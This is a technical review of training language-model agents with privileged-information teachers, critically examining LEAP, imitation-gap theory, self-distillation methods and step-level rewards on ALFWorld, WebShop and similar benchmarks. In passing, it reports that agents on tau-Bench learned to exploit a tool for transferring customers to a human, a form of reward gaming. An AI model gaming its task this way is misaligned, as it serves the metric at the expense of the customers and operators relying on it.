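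In WebShop, the cloned student's main problem was that it often bought nothing. Its price component averaged 36.8. If it kept within budget on 84% to 89% of its purchases, as the agents of 2022 did, it bought something in only a little over 40% of its episodes. That would also explain why it scored 29.4, when a rule that buys the first search result scores 45.6. One round of corrections raised the price component to 78.4, while the option component fell from 25.8 to 16.1, so the student learned to buy before it learned to choose a size or colour. The best version's largest advantage over GPT-4o was on options, where it scored 42.4 compared with 22.1, but its overall lead was only 3.4 points.

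A teacher with privileged information has much less to teach in Bash. The requests usually name the files, so there is little to search for, and a reference command that solves one task helps little with the next, whereas a fact such as "phones are usually on desks" helps in hundreds of games. GPT-4o also solved 71.3% of the test tasks without help. Some of the rest may be impossible for any agent, because Westenfelder and colleagues later found that 30% of the reference commands in the Bash data were wrong. Choudhury and Sodhi conclude that a student will struggle to beat a teacher that is already strong.

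They also tested whether privileged information helps without corrections. They had GPT-4o play ALFWorld with access to the answers, under the same rule against revealing them, and trained a student on its successful games. This student solved 42.5% of unseen games. Choudhury and Sodhi argue that it had never seen a failure and so didn't know how to recover from one, which led it to invent objects or return to the same place repeatedly. That could explain why it did worse than a student trained with corrections, but not why it did worse than the cloned student, which had also seen only demonstrations and solved 65.7%. A more likely cause is that GPT-4o did little searching because it knew where everything was, so its games contained few examples of how to look for something. When this student did win, it needed only 8.4 actions on average.

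After one round of training on ALFWorld and WebShop together, the student solved 91.0% of unseen ALFWorld games, the same as a model trained only on ALFWorld. On WebShop it scored 37.9, compared with 51.8 for a model trained only on WebShop. Choudhury and Sodhi attribute this gap to the imbalance between the two datasets.

### An 8B model as its own teacher

GPT-4o may not be necessary as the teacher if most of the benefit comes from the privileged information. Choudhury and Sodhi tested this by making Llama3-8B its own teacher. The model attempted tasks without the answers, then corrected its failures while it could see the answers.

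| Teacher | ALFWorld unseen: clone, round 1, round 2 | WebShop score: clone, round 1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.7%, 91.0%, 83.6% | 29.4, 51.8, 61.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 65.7%, 82.1%, 91.8% | 29.4, 36.8, 39.8 |

In ALFWorld, the small teacher's student needed one more round to reach the level GPT-4o's student reached in the first. In WebShop, it never came close to GPT-4o's student and still scored below the rule that buys the first result. ALFWorld's privileged information includes the step-by-step solution, so a teacher needs little skill to turn it into a correction. In WebShop, the teacher sees only a list of requirements and a product name, and has to judge whether the student should keep looking, go back or buy. Choudhury and Sodhi give a similar explanation.

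The self-taught student still relied partly on GPT-4o, which had written the reasons in the demonstrations that both students started from. A good starting policy also matters, because the training examples come from the student's own episodes. Choudhury and Sodhi expect that a student with a weak one might never start to improve.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, an October 2026 paper on training small models to advise agents, cites a study that helps explain when this kind of self-teaching works. According to the paper, the study found that a model can learn from a copy of itself with privileged information when that information is a rule that applies to many inputs, but not when it is specific to one input, such as the answer to one problem. A phone's location in one game is specific to that game, but LEAP's prompt requires general reasons, which turns the location into something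 closer to a rule.

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) gives the teacher general information from the start. The teacher and the student are also copies of the same model, but only the teacher sees written guidance on strategy, tools and common mistakes. For ALFWorld, the researchers drafted guidance for each task type from students' failures, and GPT-5.4 refined it. Because the guidance is general, the teacher can't reveal a hidden location to the student.

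### Three ways to train on a correction

Each correction pairs the student's own reason and action with the teacher's better version for the same history. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the teacher's version from each pair, adding it to the earlier data and raising its probability.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses both. Let $h$ be the history, $y$ the student's reason and action, $\tilde{y}$ the corrected ones, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the student before the update and $\pi$ the student being trained. The loss for one pair is

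$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tilde{y}\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tilde{y}\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid h)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new student must stay to the old one. Choudhury and Sodhi hoped that this link to the old student would make it unnecessary to keep the earlier data.

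The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. In the cellphone game, the loss falls if the student becomes less likely to go to drawer 2, even if the student goes to drawer 3 instead of the desk, whereas supervised fine-tuning rewards only going to the desk.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, or KTO, trains on single examples labelled good or bad. Choudhury and Sodhi gave the bad examples a weight of zero, so the student learned only from the corrections, much as in supervised fine-tuning. All three methods started from the same cloned student and ran for one round.

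| Method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned student | 68.6% | 65.7% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 74.3% | 71.6% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 74.3% | 70.9% |
| KTO, bad examples ignored | 87.1% | 88.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.4% | 91.0% |

Choudhury and Sodhi conclude that supervised fine-tuning wins because it uses the corrections more aggressively, and the KTO result supports this. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 60 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO and KTO. The lower rate could explain some of DPO's small improvement, but not all of it, because KTO used the same rate and gained about four times as much in unseen rooms. A fair test of DPO would need a search over learning rates.

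Choudhury and Sodhi did not compare LEAP with reinforcement learning, which they considered impractical for language-model agents. Reinforcement learning has since become practical for these agents, and after such training, the model that Chen and Chen tested solved the same share of unseen ALFWorld games as LEAP's best student.

### The WebShop figures

LEAP's WebShop results are task scores, not success rates. In the 2024 preprint, Choudhury and Sodhi printed these scores with percent signs next to the success rates for ALFWorld and InterCode, but the conference version drops the signs from its main results. The paper gives no WebShop success rate, so readers can't tell how often the student bought a product that met every requirement. The best score is given as 61.4 in one sentence and 61.8 everywhere else.

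| Agent | WebShop task score |
|---|---|
| Rule that buys the first result (2022) | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o playing alone | 58.4 |
| Imitation (2022) | 59.9 |
| LEAP, best round | 61.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (2022) | 62.4 |
| Human experts (2022) | 82.1 |

LEAP's gain of 32 points therefore brings it to about the score Yao and colleagues had reached two years earlier. Choudhury and Sodhi include the 2022 imitation agent among their baselines but not the version with reinforcement learning, which scored slightly higher than LEAP. However, LEAP's student is one general model that writes its own queries, while the older agent had separate models for searching and clicking.

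The number of training tasks is also puzzling, because WebShop has only 12,087 requests, including 500 for testing and 1,000 for development. Choudhury and Sodhi report 12,086 training tasks and 500 test tasks, and give WebShop's size as the sum, 12,586. If all the training tasks came from the 12,087 requests, they included at least 499 of the 500 test tasks.

The figure may have a harmless explanation. Software that numbers tasks from 0 gives the last of 12,087 tasks the number 12,086, so the figure could describe the whole data file even if the training run skipped the test tasks. The paper doesn't state whether the run skipped them, but the list of task numbers used in training would settle the question. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, by comparison, used 3,000 tasks for training and 200 for validation, and kept the 500 test tasks separate.

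If the sets overlapped, the student could have trained on corrections for the same requests it was tested on, and 61.8 would overstate how well it handles new ones. This concern doesn't apply to the ALFWorld and InterCode results, because their test tasks were separate from the training tasks.

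## How much hidden information a teacher can use

Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in any of four closed cabinets, and the agent needs one command to go to a cabinet and another to open it. A teacher that reads the hidden state goes straight to the right cabinet and opens it. It goes to each cabinet a quarter of the time, and the history doesn't indicate which one to choose, so a student that clones its demonstrations can do no better than pick a cabinet at random. If that cabinet is empty, the student has no example of what to do next, because the teacher never opened an empty one.

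The student may then stop searching, or keep picking cabinets at random and sometimes recheck one. A systematic searcher opens the cabinets one by one and remembers which were empty.

| Chance of finding the mug within | 2 commands | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic search | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Cloned student that keeps picking at random | 25% | 44% | 58% | 68% |
| Cloned student that stops after one cabinet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
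| Student corrected by the informed teacher | 6% | 17% | 28% | 42% |

The last row is for a student trained with DAgger, assuming it remembers everything and matches the teacher's corrections perfectly on average. It does worse than the student that forgets. When the student arrives at a closed cabinet, the teacher knows whether the mug is inside. In one game out of four the correction is "open the cabinet", and in the other three it is "go to" a different one. The student can't tell these games apart, so it learns to open the cabinet a quarter of the time and otherwise to leave without looking.

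The cabinet doors cause this problem. If the student could see a cabinet's contents on arrival, as it can with a desk or a countertop in ALFWorld, the corrections would send it to the unchecked places in equal proportions. The student would then search systematically and find the mug within four moves.

### The average of informed choices

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, state the general rule. A student that copies perfectly ends up with the average of the teacher's choices over all the hidden states that fit what the student has seen:

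$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right].$$

Here $S$ is the full state, $f$ is the filter that removes whatever the student cannot see, and $o$ is what remains, including the student's memory.

In one example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it sees only a short distance. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. The student learns the average of the teacher's actions, so it steps left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. If the ends are 10 steps away and the agent sees one step ahead, this random walk takes 81 steps on average to see an end. An agent that kept going in one direction would need nine. When Weihs and colleagues trained students on a two-dimensional version, the students learned better policies when their teacher's field of view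 was closest to their own.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies why a student that clones demonstrations can fail to use the information it collects. In the test problem, one of five levers is correct in each episode. The teacher knows which one, while the student receives a noisy signal of right or wrong after each pull. At many noise settings, the cloned student picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in about one episode in five, even after 2,000 pulls. In the demonstrations, a lever pulled earlier was usually the correct one, so the student treated its own first guess as if the teacher had made it. Engineers of self-driving cars have reported the same fault, known as latching, in models that repeat their last steering or braking action.

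A student trained on its own episodes matched the teacher at every setting where the signal carried any information. But in that problem the teacher's action, pulling a lever, also tests whether the lever is right. In the cabinet problem, a student can find the mug only by opening doors, while an informed teacher opens one door per game.

### Actions an informed teacher never takes

In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses among several doors. One door opens with a code that never changes and always gives a reward of 1. The others need no code. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, and the good door changes in every episode. With four doors, a teacher that knows which door is good always gets 2. An agent without that information can do no better than learn the code and get 1. A student that copies the teacher opens one of the three codeless doors at random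 and gets $(2-2-2)/3 \approx -0.67$ on average.

More corrections don't help, because the teacher never needs the code and so never enters it. Copying the teacher first and then switching to reinforcement learning is worse than reinforcement learning alone, because the student would have to unlearn its habit and then find the right code by chance.

*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, by Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), calls a teacher impossibly good if its extra information lets it earn more reward than any policy could without that information. The paper sets out conditions under which the teacher's advice alone is still enough for a student to find the best policy that doesn't need the extra information. For other cases, it proposes a method that also uses the environment's rewards. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives an example from fruit picking.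 A robot should turn a borderline fruit to inspect it from all sides before picking it, but a teacher that already knows which fruit is ripe never demonstrates this.

### LEAP's guarantee

LEAP's teacher is informed too, so LEAP faces the same problem. Choudhury and Sodhi prove that after $N$ rounds, at least one of the resulting students $\pi$ satisfies

$$\bar J(\pi) \ge \bar J(\pi^E) - H\,(\epsilon + \gamma_N).$$

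- $\bar J(\pi)$ is the student's expected reward per step, averaged over the episode.
- $\bar J(\pi^E)$ is the same quantity for the teacher when it acts with the hidden state.
- $H$ is the teacher's recoverability coefficient, the counterpart of $u$ in the DAgger bound: the most that one action can change the total reward if the teacher then takes over.
- $\epsilon$ is the average realizability gap. At each step, it adds up the differences between the probabilities that the teacher and the best history-based policy give to each action. This sum runs from 0 for identical choices to 2 for choices with nothing in common. The gap is the average over the episode, taken for whichever way of playing makes it largest.
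- $\gamma_N$ is the average regret, the amount by which the training updates fall short of the best single policy in hindsight. It shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

More information raises the teacher's reward and lowers $H$, because an informed teacher recovers from mistakes more easily. It also widens the realizability gap.

The formula gives no useful guarantee for the four cabinets. With eight commands and a reward of 1 for finding the mug, the teacher's average is 1/8, or 0.125. At the first step, the teacher puts all its probability on one cabinet, so its expected difference from any uninformed policy is 1.5, and the average gap over eight steps is at least 0.19. A wasted command can turn a success into a failure when only just enough commands remain, so $H$ is 1 and the right side is negative. In ALFWorld, with 30 steps and a reward only for success, the teacher's term is at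 most 0.033. With $H$ again 1, the gap and the regret together would have to be below 0.033 for the guarantee to be positive. The theorem identifies which quantities raise or lower the guarantee but can't predict a success rate.

The guarantee also assumes more than LEAP provides. It requires the set of possible students to include every policy based on the history, but the real student is a fine-tuned network with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The proof also relies on a teacher that labels every situation the student reaches, but GPT-4o corrects only failed episodes. The guarantee covers only the best round, so it doesn't rule out setbacks such as the one in ALFWorld's second round.

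### A teacher held close to an uninformed one

Since both too little and too much information can hurt, Choudhury and Sodhi define a compromise called the constrained privileged expert. It stays as close as possible to the informed teacher without going further than a fixed distance $\delta$ from an uninformed one:

$$\pi^E_\delta = \arg\min_{\tilde\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}\left(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi^E(\cdot\mid s)\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\left(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi^E(\cdot\mid h)\right)\leq\delta.$$

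The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they match. The informed teacher chooses actions based on the state $s$, and the uninformed teacher chooses them based on the history $h$. By a standard inequality, the realizability gap is then at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$.

In the cabinet problem, an uninformed teacher gives each cabinet a probability of 0.25. A constrained teacher that gives the right cabinet 0.5 and splits the rest evenly is at a distance of 0.14 from the uninformed teacher, so the cap is 0.54, and the actual gap is 0.5. A teacher that is certain of the right cabinet is at a distance of 1.39, so the cap is 1.67, and the actual gap is 1.5.

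With the constrained teacher, the guarantee becomes

$$\bar J(\pi)\ge\bar J(\pi^E_\delta)-H_\delta\,\bigl(\sqrt{2\delta}+\gamma_N\bigr),$$

where $H_\delta$ is the constrained teacher's recoverability coefficient.

If $\delta$ is 0, the teacher knows no more than the student could, so the student can copy every choice, but the teacher recovers badly from mistakes. A teacher with a large $\delta$ plays very well, but the student can't copy its choices. Choudhury and Sodhi conclude that a value in between is best.

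The theorem makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The inequality behind the penalty also limits the benefit, because moving the teacher a distance $\delta$ away from the uninformed one can raise its average reward by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$ times the uninformed teacher's own $H$. The guarantee can therefore improve only if the information also makes $H$ smaller, meaning it helps the teacher repair mistakes. A teacher that can see which object is wrongly in the microwave may well repair mistakes better, but this has to be measured.

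Choudhury and Sodhi derive a way to compute the constrained teacher by collecting candidate corrections from both the informed and the uninformed teacher, weighting each by its probability under both, and drawing one. LEAP does not do this because it requires the teacher's probabilities, which they could not get from GPT-4o. Instead, they prompt GPT-4o to use the information without revealing it, so LEAP has no actual value of $\delta$.

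### Five levels of privilege

To test the trade-off, Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five versions of the teacher's prompt, each encouraging GPT-4o to use more of the hidden information than the last. The level 2 prompt tells GPT-4o to use the information "sparingly", and the level 4 prompt tells it to "feel free to include" the information. They ran one round of LEAP on ALFWorld with each version.

| Student | Success rate | What the teacher's corrections were like |
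|---|---|---|
| Cloned, before any corrections | 65.7% | |
| Trained on level 1 | 73.1% | Reasons the student could have reached, but sometimes the wrong action |
| Trained on level 3 | 91% | The right action, with a general reason, such as that kettles are often on stove burners |
| Trained on level 5 | 5.2% | The right action, with the hidden information stated as the reason |

Level 1 used no hidden information, so the first 7 points of improvement came from ordinary corrections by a stronger model. The other 18 came from the hidden information. The success rate dropped sharply beyond level 3. The level 5 student won about seven of the 134 unseen games, a far lower success rate than the cloned student's.

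This is strong evidence that a badly worded prompt can ruin the student, but weaker evidence for the theory of $\delta$. The five prompts varied both how much the teacher's actions depended on the hidden state and whether the teacher wrote the hidden facts into its reasons. A student trained on level 5 learns to begin each turn by stating where the object is. At test time it doesn't know the location, so it presumably makes one up and goes there. The theorem can't separate the two effects because it treats a reason and an action as a single choice, but an experiment could, by training one student on level 5's actions with level 3's reasons.

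The test also covers only one round on one benchmark. The percentages match whole numbers of wins in the 134 test games, so Choudhury and Sodhi compared the prompts on the same games they used for their main results. If they chose the final prompt this way, the 91% is slightly inflated, but not enough to matter given differences this large.

### When to copy and when to use rewards

Copying an informed teacher can fail however much data the student has. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one step, two states, two observations and two actions, in which the copied policy falls short of the best uninformed policy by a fixed amount. The copied policy depends only on how often the teacher takes each action, whereas the best uninformed policy takes into account the size of each possible loss.

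They also give a condition under which copying works with a reasonable amount of data and computation. The first observation must determine the state, and after that the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the next state. A student can then track the hidden state exactly. ALFWorld fails this condition only at the start, because the opening text doesn't reveal where the mug is. Its rules are deterministic, so once the agent knows where everything is, it can keep track of every change.

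*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies the milder case in which each observation usually reveals the state but is sometimes misleading. If the environment is deterministic, evidence about the state builds up with every step, and copying the teacher comes close to the best possible result. In a random environment, the state keeps changing in ways that old observations can't predict, so some of the copying error remains no matter how much history the student reads. Reinforcement learning avoids this error because it looks for the actions with the highest expected reward given the student's uncertainty, instead of trying to match a teacher that knows the state.

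Song and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots. With deterministic motion, students trained with DAgger did best on all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning. With random noise added to the motors, reinforcement learning did better, and its lead generally grew with the noise. Giving the DAgger students more past frames didn't help.

They also found that when the noise level was 0.2, students did better with teachers trained at a higher noise level, by a wide margin on the humanoid robot and a small one on the dog. The advantage disappeared when the motion was deterministic. Teachers trained under more noise choose similar actions in similar states, so a student that confuses two such states still performs almost as well. LEAP's restriction on what GPT-4o may reveal also makes a teacher easier to copy, but it changes the teacher's instructions instead of its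 training.

ALFWorld's deterministic rules are not enough to make copying the right choice. Song and colleagues assume that observations bring useful information whatever the agent does, so their theory doesn't cover problems where the agent must look for that information, such as searching ALFWorld's closed cabinets.

Weihs and colleagues' own remedy, called ADVISOR, decides between copying and reward at every step. An extra network sees only what the student sees and tries to predict the teacher's action. If it succeeds, the student could in principle do the same, so the training leans on copying. If it fails, the training leans on reward. The loss is

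$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\cdot \mathrm{CE}(\pi_{\text{teacher}},\pi) + (1-w)\cdot L_{\text{RL}}\right],$$

where CE is the usual copying loss, $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss, and the weight $w$ moves from 1 towards 0 as the extra network's predictions get worse. On thirteen tasks, including the doors with the code, ADVISOR did better than copying alone, reinforcement learning alone and fixed combinations of the two. In the cabinet problem it would copy the teacher once the student had found the mug, and rely on reward during the search.

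### The same model as teacher and student

In LEAP's self-teaching experiment, the same model was teacher and student, and only the teacher's prompt contained the privileged information. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, February 2026) presents two methods that build this set-up into the training objective. The methods are meant for learning from stronger models whose actions are visible but whose reasoning is hidden.

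Let $I$ be the privileged information, $h$ the context that both roles share, $o$ a whole attempt at the task and $R(o)$ its reward. In $\pi$-Distill, the informed version of the model makes the attempts, and training maximises $\alpha J_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)J_{\text{student}}$, where

$$J_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h,I)}[R(o)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid h,I)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h)\right),$$

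$$J_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h,I)}\left[\frac{\pi(o\mid h)}{\pi(o\mid h,I)}R(o)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid h,I)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h)\right).$$

The teacher's formula rewards the informed version for succeeding and penalises it for straying from what the uninformed version would do. This is close to LEAP's constrained teacher, with the penalty weight $\beta$ in place of the limit $\delta$. LEAP enforces its constraint through a prompt, whereas here training enforces it. The student's formula trains the uninformed version to reproduce the successful attempts, and the fraction corrects for their having come from the informed version. Each formula treats the other version as fixed, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two formulas.

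In on-policy self-distillation, or OPSD, the uninformed version makes the attempts:

$$J_{\text{OPSD}}=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h)}[R(o)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h,I)\right).$$

Informed attempts succeed on tasks the model could not solve alone, which gives $\pi$-Distill rewards to learn from early on. But like the recorded walks to the cabinet, they leave out the situations an uninformed agent gets into. OPSD trains in those situations, as DAgger does, but earns few rewards if the model is weak.

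Penaloza and colleagues tested both methods on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, and on the retail part of $\tau$-Bench, where an agent serves a shop's customers by calling software tools. Trip planning had 45 training tasks and 180 test tasks, and retail had 500 training tasks and 115 test tasks. The privileged information came from successful attempts by the model DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, 15,885 for retail and 1,986 for travel. It was either the complete tool calls, the names of the tools alone, or a hint that the student model wrote after reading the attempt.

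On both benchmarks, $\pi$-Distill beat the usual industry recipe of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even when that recipe could use DeepSeek's full reasoning. OPSD beat the recipe in some cases. $\pi$-Distill worked best with information that helped the teacher without moving it far from the student, which agrees with LEAP's trade-off. For OPSD, the amount of information mattered more. The scores are not comparable with other $\tau$-Bench results, because the researchers used a cheaper model to simulate the customer and removed the tool for transferring customers to a human, which agents had learned to exploit.

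### Predicting which information helps

The choice of information is expensive to test, because each candidate needs its own training run. Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, an October study, compared 16 choices and looked for a cheaper way to rank them. They used a version of OPSD without the reward:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h_t,I)\right)\right].$$

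$L$ is the number of tokens in the attempt, and $h_t$ is everything before token $t$.

The order of the two distributions in the KL term affects what a student learns from a teacher with hidden information. For a given history, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's choices leads the student to the ordinary average of the teacher's probabilities across games. Minimising this loss leads it to their geometric average, which is low for any action that the teacher considers very unlikely in even some of the games. Suppose that in the cabinet problem a note on the fridge says where the mug is. In each game the informed model gives the right cabinet a probability of 0.9, each wrong one 0.01, and reading the note 0.07. A student trained on samples of these choices would read the note 7% of the time. A student that minimised the KL loss would read it 36% of the time, because the informed model gives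 the note 0.07 in every game but gives each cabinet only 0.01 in three games out of four. This loss can therefore preserve a search action that ordinary copying would make rare, provided the informed model still gives it some probability.

Zou and colleagues trained one Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and two with 4 billion, one of which was a "thinking" model that reasons at length before it acts. They used ALFWorld, AppWorld (tasks in simulated phone and web apps) and the retail part of $\tau^2$-Bench, a successor to $\tau$-Bench. The information came from successful attempts by two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus. It was the attempt itself (with or without the observations and reasoning), a summary, a checklist, or a "skill", which combines an analysis of mistakes with reusable strategies. The students also wrote some summaries and skills.

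Whole attempts usually worked better than hints, and skills were usually the best kind of hint. On ALFWorld and AppWorld, including the observations helped the two non-thinking models. The thinking model often got worse when given more detailed information. The choice of model that wrote the information mattered most for hints. For the small non-thinking model on ALFWorld, hints from GLM-5.2 led to scores up to 36 points higher than hints from Qwen3.7-Plus, while for whole attempts the difference was at most 3.2 points on any benchmark.

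The success of whole attempts seems to conflict with the finding, cited in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, that self-teaching works with general rules but not with the answer to a single problem, because a whole attempt is specific to one game. But in ALFWorld, a whole attempt also contains steps common to every game of its type, such as taking a cloth to a sink before putting it away. A student can learn those steps even if the cloth's location is useless to it.

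Zou and colleagues compared three measures that are available before training. Each correlation below compares a measure's ranking of the choices of information with their ranking by how well the trained students did. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means they are in reverse order. Each measure has nine correlations, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

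| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with the trained student's success |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | How many more tasks the model solves when it can see the information | 0.81 to 0.96 on AppWorld; −0.56 to 0.46 on ALFWorld; −0.06 to 0.71 on $\tau^2$ |
| Size of the shift | How much the information changes the probabilities of the words the student wrote | 0.65 to 0.95 in eight cases; −0.84 for the thinking model on $\tau^2$ |
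| Shift at errors | How much more the information lowers those probabilities at the student's mistakes than at the same step of other attempts at the same task | 0.10 to 0.94, positive in all nine cases |

Utility fails on ALFWorld because the informed model sometimes copies the last action of the reference attempt without the steps before it. An agent can't put down a mug it hasn't picked up, so copying the last action presumably wastes the turn and makes useful information look useless. On $\tau^2$, the informed model sometimes copies an answer without making the changes to the shop's database that the task requires.

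To measure the shift at errors, Zou and colleagues first have another model mark the mistakes in the student's failed attempts. If the student wrote a word at a mistake with probability 0.6 and the informed version gives it 0.1, that word contributes $\ln(0.6/0.1) = \ln 6 \approx 1.8$. They average over the words in the step and subtract the average for the same step in other attempts at the task. A positive result means that the information lowers the probability of mistakes more than it lowers the probability of everything else.

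This measure is reliable only in comparison with the other two. Each correlation is computed from at most 16 choices of information, many of them variants of one another, so a correlation of 0.10 cannot be distinguished from chance. Using the measure to choose the information for each task produced better students than choosing at random, most clearly when the candidates differed widely.

The size of the shift seems to contradict LEAP's experiment, where the most revealing teacher did the most damage. But a LEAP student had to reproduce the teacher's sentences, including facts it could not know, while a student trained with OPSD writes its own and learns only which of its words to make more or less likely. Only the thinking model fits LEAP's pattern. It already solved 88.9% of $\tau^2$ tasks at least once in four tries, and Zou and colleagues suggest that a large shift overwrote habits that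 were working.

Zou and colleagues also combined self-distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. They gave each token a training signal of

$$\lambda A^{\text{GRPO}} + (1-\lambda)A^{\text{OPSD}},$$

where each $A$ states how strongly that method favours the token. With whole attempts as the information, the combination could beat GRPO alone on all three benchmarks. Whole attempts remained better than skills, and skills better than checklists, even when reward made up 99% of the weight.

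## Rewards, progress measures and restarts drawn from the hidden state

GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Zou and colleagues combined with self-distillation, needs no teacher and no hidden information except the final grade. The model makes several attempts at the same task, usually eight, and every action in an attempt gets the same training signal,

$$A=\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose two of eight attempts at an ALFWorld game succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each action in the two successful attempts gets 1.73 and each action in the other six gets −0.58. A successful attempt may last 50 steps and include a dozen pointless moves, and GRPO reinforces those as strongly as the command that heated the mug. When all eight attempts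 fail, there is no signal at all.

The simulator can give more precise feedback in two ways. It can restore an earlier state and let the agent continue from there, which copies the hidden state without anyone reading it. It can also check its list of facts to measure how much of the task is done.

### Valuing a step by replaying from it

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, use restarts to find the step at which an agent went wrong. Their method, IPR, begins by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on successful demonstrations by GPT-4. It then repeats the following procedure up to four times:

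1. Restore the environment and the history to some step of a demonstration.
2. Let the student choose its own action there and finish the task.
3. Estimate the value of the student's action and of the demonstrated one. From each, a frozen copy of the cloned student finishes the task five times, and the value is the average final reward.
4. Record a mistake if the demonstrated action is worth more by a set margin and the student's attempt also ended with a lower reward.
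5. Train the student to prefer the demonstration's continuation to its own, using DPO on whole attempts and on the part after the mistake, plus supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

Suppose the student is holding a mug that it should heat, and it walks to the fridge when the demonstrated action is to go to the microwave. If four of five continuations succeed after the demonstrated action and one of five after the student's, the gap in success rate is 0.6. This exceeds the ALFWorld margin of 0.5, so the student's action counts as a mistake.

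Five continuations give a noisy estimate. If two actions are equally good and each leads to success half the time, the demonstration's action will look better by 0.6 or more in about 5% of comparisons. The margin for WebShop was only 0.01, so almost any difference passes, and only the check on the final reward filters out the noise. The method also needs many continuations, about 90 for a ten-step demonstration.

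| Llama-2-7B, average reward × 100 | WebShop | InterCode SQL | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| DPO on whole attempts (ETO) | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on step values | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

The paper reports that IPR beats ETO, the best earlier method, by 5.8% in WebShop, 7.2% in SQL, 2.5% in seen ALFWorld rooms and 3.2% in unseen ones. These are relative gains, equal to 3.9, 4.1, 1.7 and 2.3 points. The lead in unseen ALFWorld rooms is about three games out of 134, and the scores for both methods come from their best iteration. The benefit of step values is therefore clearer in WebShop and SQL than in ALFWorld.

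IPR needs resets, demonstrations and the final reward, but it doesn't read the hidden state. The hidden state still affects the step values, because every continuation takes place in the same game, with the mug in the same cabinet. An agent that walks to that cabinet first will succeed more often, so a lucky guess gets a high value.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can tolerate this because the same guess gets a low value in games where the mug is elsewhere, and averaging over many games gives the guess's expected value given the history. IPR trains only on pairs that pass a margin. A guess's large advantage in a few games stays in the data while its small disadvantages in many others drop out, so the effect of luck may not average out.

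### A progress score for a hot mug

*AgentBoard* (2024), a suite of nine text environments for testing agents, introduced a "progress rate" that measures how far an agent gets, which lets researchers detect small improvements that a success rate misses. Such a score depends on the hidden state if it is computed by checking subgoals against the game's facts.

For the task "heat the mug and put it in the cabinet", a simple score could be the share of three subgoals reached at any point in the episode: the agent has picked up the mug, the mug has become hot, and a hot mug is in a cabinet.

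| Episode | Picked up | Heated | Hot mug in cabinet | Progress | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens fifteen wrong places and runs out of steps | no | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Puts the mug in the cabinet cold | yes | no | no | 0.33 | 0 |
| Heats the mug and leaves it on the countertop | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0 |
| Finishes the task | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

Small choices in the definition can change the score. If the last subgoal were "the mug is in a cabinet", a game that starts with the mug in a cabinet would score 0.33 before the agent did anything, and putting the mug away cold would score 0.67.

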